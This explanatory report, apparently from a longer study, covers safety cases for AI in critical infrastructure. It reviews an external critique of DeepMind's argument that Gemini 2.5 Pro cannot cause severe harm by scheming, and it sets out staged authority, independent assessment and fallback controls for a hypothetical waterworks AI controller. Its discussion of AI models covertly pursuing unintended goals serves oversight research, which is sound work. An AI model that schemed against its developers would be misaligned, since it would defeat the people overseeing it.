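A review of one published case shows the problems in more detail. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked at least one of these.

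*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) praises the safety case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but identifies gaps that would matter in any such case.

| Fault | In DeepMind's case | What the waterworks' case should state |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined system | It is unclear whether the "model" includes tools, memory and guardrails | The release of the AI controller, plus the limiter, backup controller, sensors and pump |
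| Undefined harm | "Severe harm" has no definition | A chlorine concentration and how long it lasts |
| Undefined setting | "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google | The works, the range of flows and the river conditions |
| No required level of rigour | No analysis of how strong the evidence must be, given the possible harm | The tolerable rate, the confidence and the limiter's required integrity |
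| Evidence of unclear quality | Tests on selected tasks support a broad claim about real use | Who ran each test, on which version, and which failures it could miss |
| No conditions for expiry | No account of what would make the case invalid | One year, or any change to a listed part or the treatment process |

The missing expiry conditions are especially important because DeepMind has a commercial reason to change its models in ways that would make the safety case out of date. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers try to increase it. Similarly, a supplier that retrains the AI controller to save chlorine pushes it towards giving the water too little disinfectant.

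Barrett and colleagues also looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. DeepMind could reply that its case concerned scheming, not accidents. But its argument relied on ordinary oversight preventing people from causing severe harm, and the CrowdStrike crash shows that oversight can miss a single bad change.

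The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. By this standard, they judged that DeepMind's results gave only weak support to its claims about what Gemini could do in real use. By the same standard, the limiter's tests on simulated readings are no evidence that it is independent of the AI controller, because it would be just as likely to pass them if it were not. A pass with the controller's real probe fouled is strong evidence of independence.

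Their verdict also has limits. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They had little contact with the company, so DeepMind may have done some of the missing analysis without publishing it.

A completed safety case can still be worthless. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development. An owner can test a safety case by asking what the supplier changed because of it. If nobody altered a design, a limit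 or a procedure while writing it, the case was probably a bureaucratic exercise.

### Independence and access for assessors

An assessor should not work for the people who built the system. IEC 61508 requires more independence when a failure could cause more harm, ranging from assessment by a different person to a different department or organisation. The owner or the regulator should choose the assessor, and the assessor's fee should not depend on the conclusion.

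An independent review is of little use if the reviewer cannot see the evidence. The independent reviewers of DeepMind's case had to put together their own description of the system because DeepMind had not published one. METR's researchers saw far more at OpenAI, but the company decided which dates they could examine. At the waterworks, the assessor needs the hazard analysis, the original logs and both the failed and successful tests. She also needs permission to run her own tests on the limiter and to talk to the night shift without a manager present. Where a supplier has good reason to keep evidence confidential, Barrett and colleagues recommend that it say the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to a trusted reviewer under controlled access.

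The reviewers recommend that assessors list the ways a system could cause harm before they read the developer's list, and work individually before they discuss their findings. Otherwise they tend to overlook what the developer overlooked. Assessors should also try to show that the system is unsafe, because its developer has already spent months looking for reasons to believe it is safe.

A first round of review took six people about one day a week for three months, or about 78 working days. At an invented rate of £1,000 a day, a similar review for the waterworks would cost £78,000. Suppose the AI controller saves £300 a week in chemicals at each works, as in the earlier example of ten works. The review would cost five years of savings at one works, but six months of savings across all ten. Water companies with the same controller therefore have good reason to share an assessment of it, then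 pay for a shorter one of each site's pipes, probes and staff. The assessor can also save money by checking the definitions first. The DeepMind reviewers found serious gaps early, and note that with closer contact they could have sent the case back before finishing the review.

### What the person who signs should understand

An assessor gives an opinion, but someone with authority over the infrastructure has to accept the risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and advise owners to settle roles in advance to avoid confusion over liability. According to Mondaq, an American power company could face a negligence claim for inadequate testing or oversight after a failure, and its supplier could face a product defect claim. Standard insurance policies may exclude losses involving AI, so whoever accepts the risk should know what the company's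 policy covers.

The decision-maker should also understand the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is becoming harder to assume, because AI can now write documents that look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system. They propose that she show she can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. She would also record what she doesn't understand and whether it matters.

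Before a technician freezes the limiter's probe during the fault tests, the chief engineer at the works could predict which alarm will sound, which controller will take over and how high the chlorine will rise. If she is wrong, either she has misunderstood the design or the safety case describes it badly, and either is a good reason not to sign yet.

The method is at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an invented robotics company and on a published argument about the dangers of AI, but nobody has yet taken the tests they devised for decision-makers. They also found that customers would benefit from safety cases for general-purpose AI models, but the leading developers don't make them available. A utility that wants to use an agent built on such a model therefore has to base its safety case mainly on its own barriers and tests.

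### Granting authority in stages

The owner can give the AI controller a little authority, collect evidence, and then decide whether the evidence justifies giving it more.

| Stage | What the AI controller may do | Evidence to enter | Conditions for going back | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Show a proposed dose while the backup controller runs the works | Hazard analysis; passes on recorded data, in simulation and with the real controllers connected to a simulated plant | It proposes a harmful dose, or staff copy its doses without checking | Operations manager |
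| Approved actions | Dose the water every 15 minutes, if a person approves | A year of proposals, including a flood, with no harmful dose; the limiter's 299 demands and fault tests; staff who catch planted bad proposals | It proposes a harmful dose, or staff approve a planted one | Operations manager and chief engineer |
| Automatic control within narrow limits | Set the dose every minute through the small pump, at flows up to 200 cubic metres an hour | Stable control in a simulator fed with live river data; proof that it cannot reach the large pump; a switch on the bypass that triggers a handover; timed staff drills | The limiter acts, the controller requests a harmful dose, or anyone changes the software | Chief engineer, after an independent assessor reports |
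| Wider limits | Use the large pump at every flow in the claim | 30,000 clean hours on one version, over at least a year; an independent assessment of the full safety case; a holding tank for high flows | A dangerous demand, a harmful overdose at any works, or the end of the claim's year | Chief executive and chief engineer, plus a regulator where the law requires it |

Once an engineer has found the cause of any of these failures, the AI controller restarts at the highest stage that the remaining evidence supports. The supplier signs for the accuracy of its statements, but it can't accept the risk on behalf of the town.

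Taking control away from the AI should be much easier than returning it. Any operator on shift should be able to switch to the backup controller without asking permission, and nobody should have to justify a false alarm to a manager worried about the chemical bill. Returning control to the AI should require the signatures for that stage. The American practices of October 2026 include a similar rule for AI developers, who should start or resume a test only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment.

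The owner wants 30,000 hours of evidence before she trusts the AI controller, but she can't collect it without letting the controller run something. In the third stage, it runs the small pump, which carries much less risk because that pump can't raise the chlorine above 4 milligrams per litre at any normal flow. The small pump can maintain the usual 2 milligrams per litre at flows of up to 200 cubic metres an hour. When the flow is higher, or the water needs more chlorine than the small pump can deliver, the backup controller takes over with the large pump. It must also take over if the chlorine falls too low.

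During this stage, high chlorine should never trigger the limiter, which acts at 4.4. If it does, an assumption has failed. Somebody may have opened the bypass, the flow may have fallen below 100, or a probe may be wrong. A single activation is therefore enough to send the controller back.

The works should also record every dose the controller requests, including those the pump cannot deliver. If the controller requests 700 grams an hour when the flow is 100 cubic metres an hour, the pump's limit keeps the water safe. The request still counts as a dangerous demand, because the large pump would have produced a harmful 7 milligrams per litre. This stage also shows how the controller responds to its own doses, which shadow operation does not, at least until it reaches the pump's limit.

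Suppose the small pump is enough for two-thirds of the year. One works would then need just over five years to collect 30,000 hours. Ten works together would need about six months, but they should still wait a full year to cover every season.

None of those hours include high flows, so the fourth stage begins with a gap in the evidence. While that gap remains, the works can hold treated water in a tank at high flows until it passes a check by a separate probe. An hour's water at the highest flow needs a 400-cubic-metre tank. If the flow is high for the remaining third of the year, ten works will collect 30,000 high-flow hours in just over a year. The owner can then consider whether to stop holding the water.

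A utility could use the same stages for a language-model agent that plans grid maintenance, but if it followed the agencies' advice, it would keep the agent at the first stage for anything that affects safety. The agent could propose which line to repair next, and an engineer would check the proposal against the original inspection records.

### Do these demands delay benefits?

Waiting years for all this costs money, as a supplier may object, but at the waterworks the amount is modest. Extra chemicals at £300 a week come to about £47,000 for one works over three years. Suppose the owner skipped the wait and the AI controller produced ten times as many dangerous demands as the claim allows. Even with a limiter that met its target, the town would have a 23 per cent chance of an overdose in those three years, a risk few people would accept to save £47,000.

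The objection is much stronger when existing practice is dangerous. Suppose a hundred works use conventional controllers that each cause an overdose every 300,000 hours, or about every 34 years. Together they have almost three overdoses a year. If an AI system met the target of one per million hours, they would have fewer than one, so each year of delay would mean about two more overdoses.

If a regulator had required Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death before allowing any driverless taxi, Waymo could not have built up its safety record, and some of the reduction in injuries would probably not have happened.

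This is a good argument against demanding all the evidence at the start, but not against granting authority in stages, since Waymo built its record by starting with limited operation and expanding it. The early stages also bring some of the benefits. An AI controller that only gives advice can warn staff that the river is about to turn dirty, and one that controls the small pump can reduce chemical use for much of the year.

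These demands are compatible with holding AI to the same safety standard as the equipment it replaces, though some complain that they set a higher one. The tolerable rate of overdoses should be the same for an AI controller, a conventional controller and a person turning a valve, because an overdose is equally harmful in each case. But the new evidence needed to show that each meets that rate can differ. A conventional controller may have run at the same works for twenty years, and an engineer can read its program. An AI controller has neither advantage when first installed.

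The complaint is fair where nobody has checked the older equipment. Even a claim under IEC 61508 may not be based on a measured failure rate, and many old systems may not meet that standard. An owner who treats the conventional controller as the safe option should examine its record and test it against the same hazards as the AI system. The owner may find that a second probe and a holding tank would make the works much safer with either controller.

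A utility can also reverse a decision to wait more easily than it can stop depending on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares the spread of AI in infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues argue that safeguards will become much more expensive to add once AI is embedded, and that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene. The comparison can't show how long a particular utility should wait, but it suggests which problems to avoid. For the waterworks, this means using the backup controller regularly and keeping enough staff who can run the plant without AI, even after the AI controller reaches the final stage.
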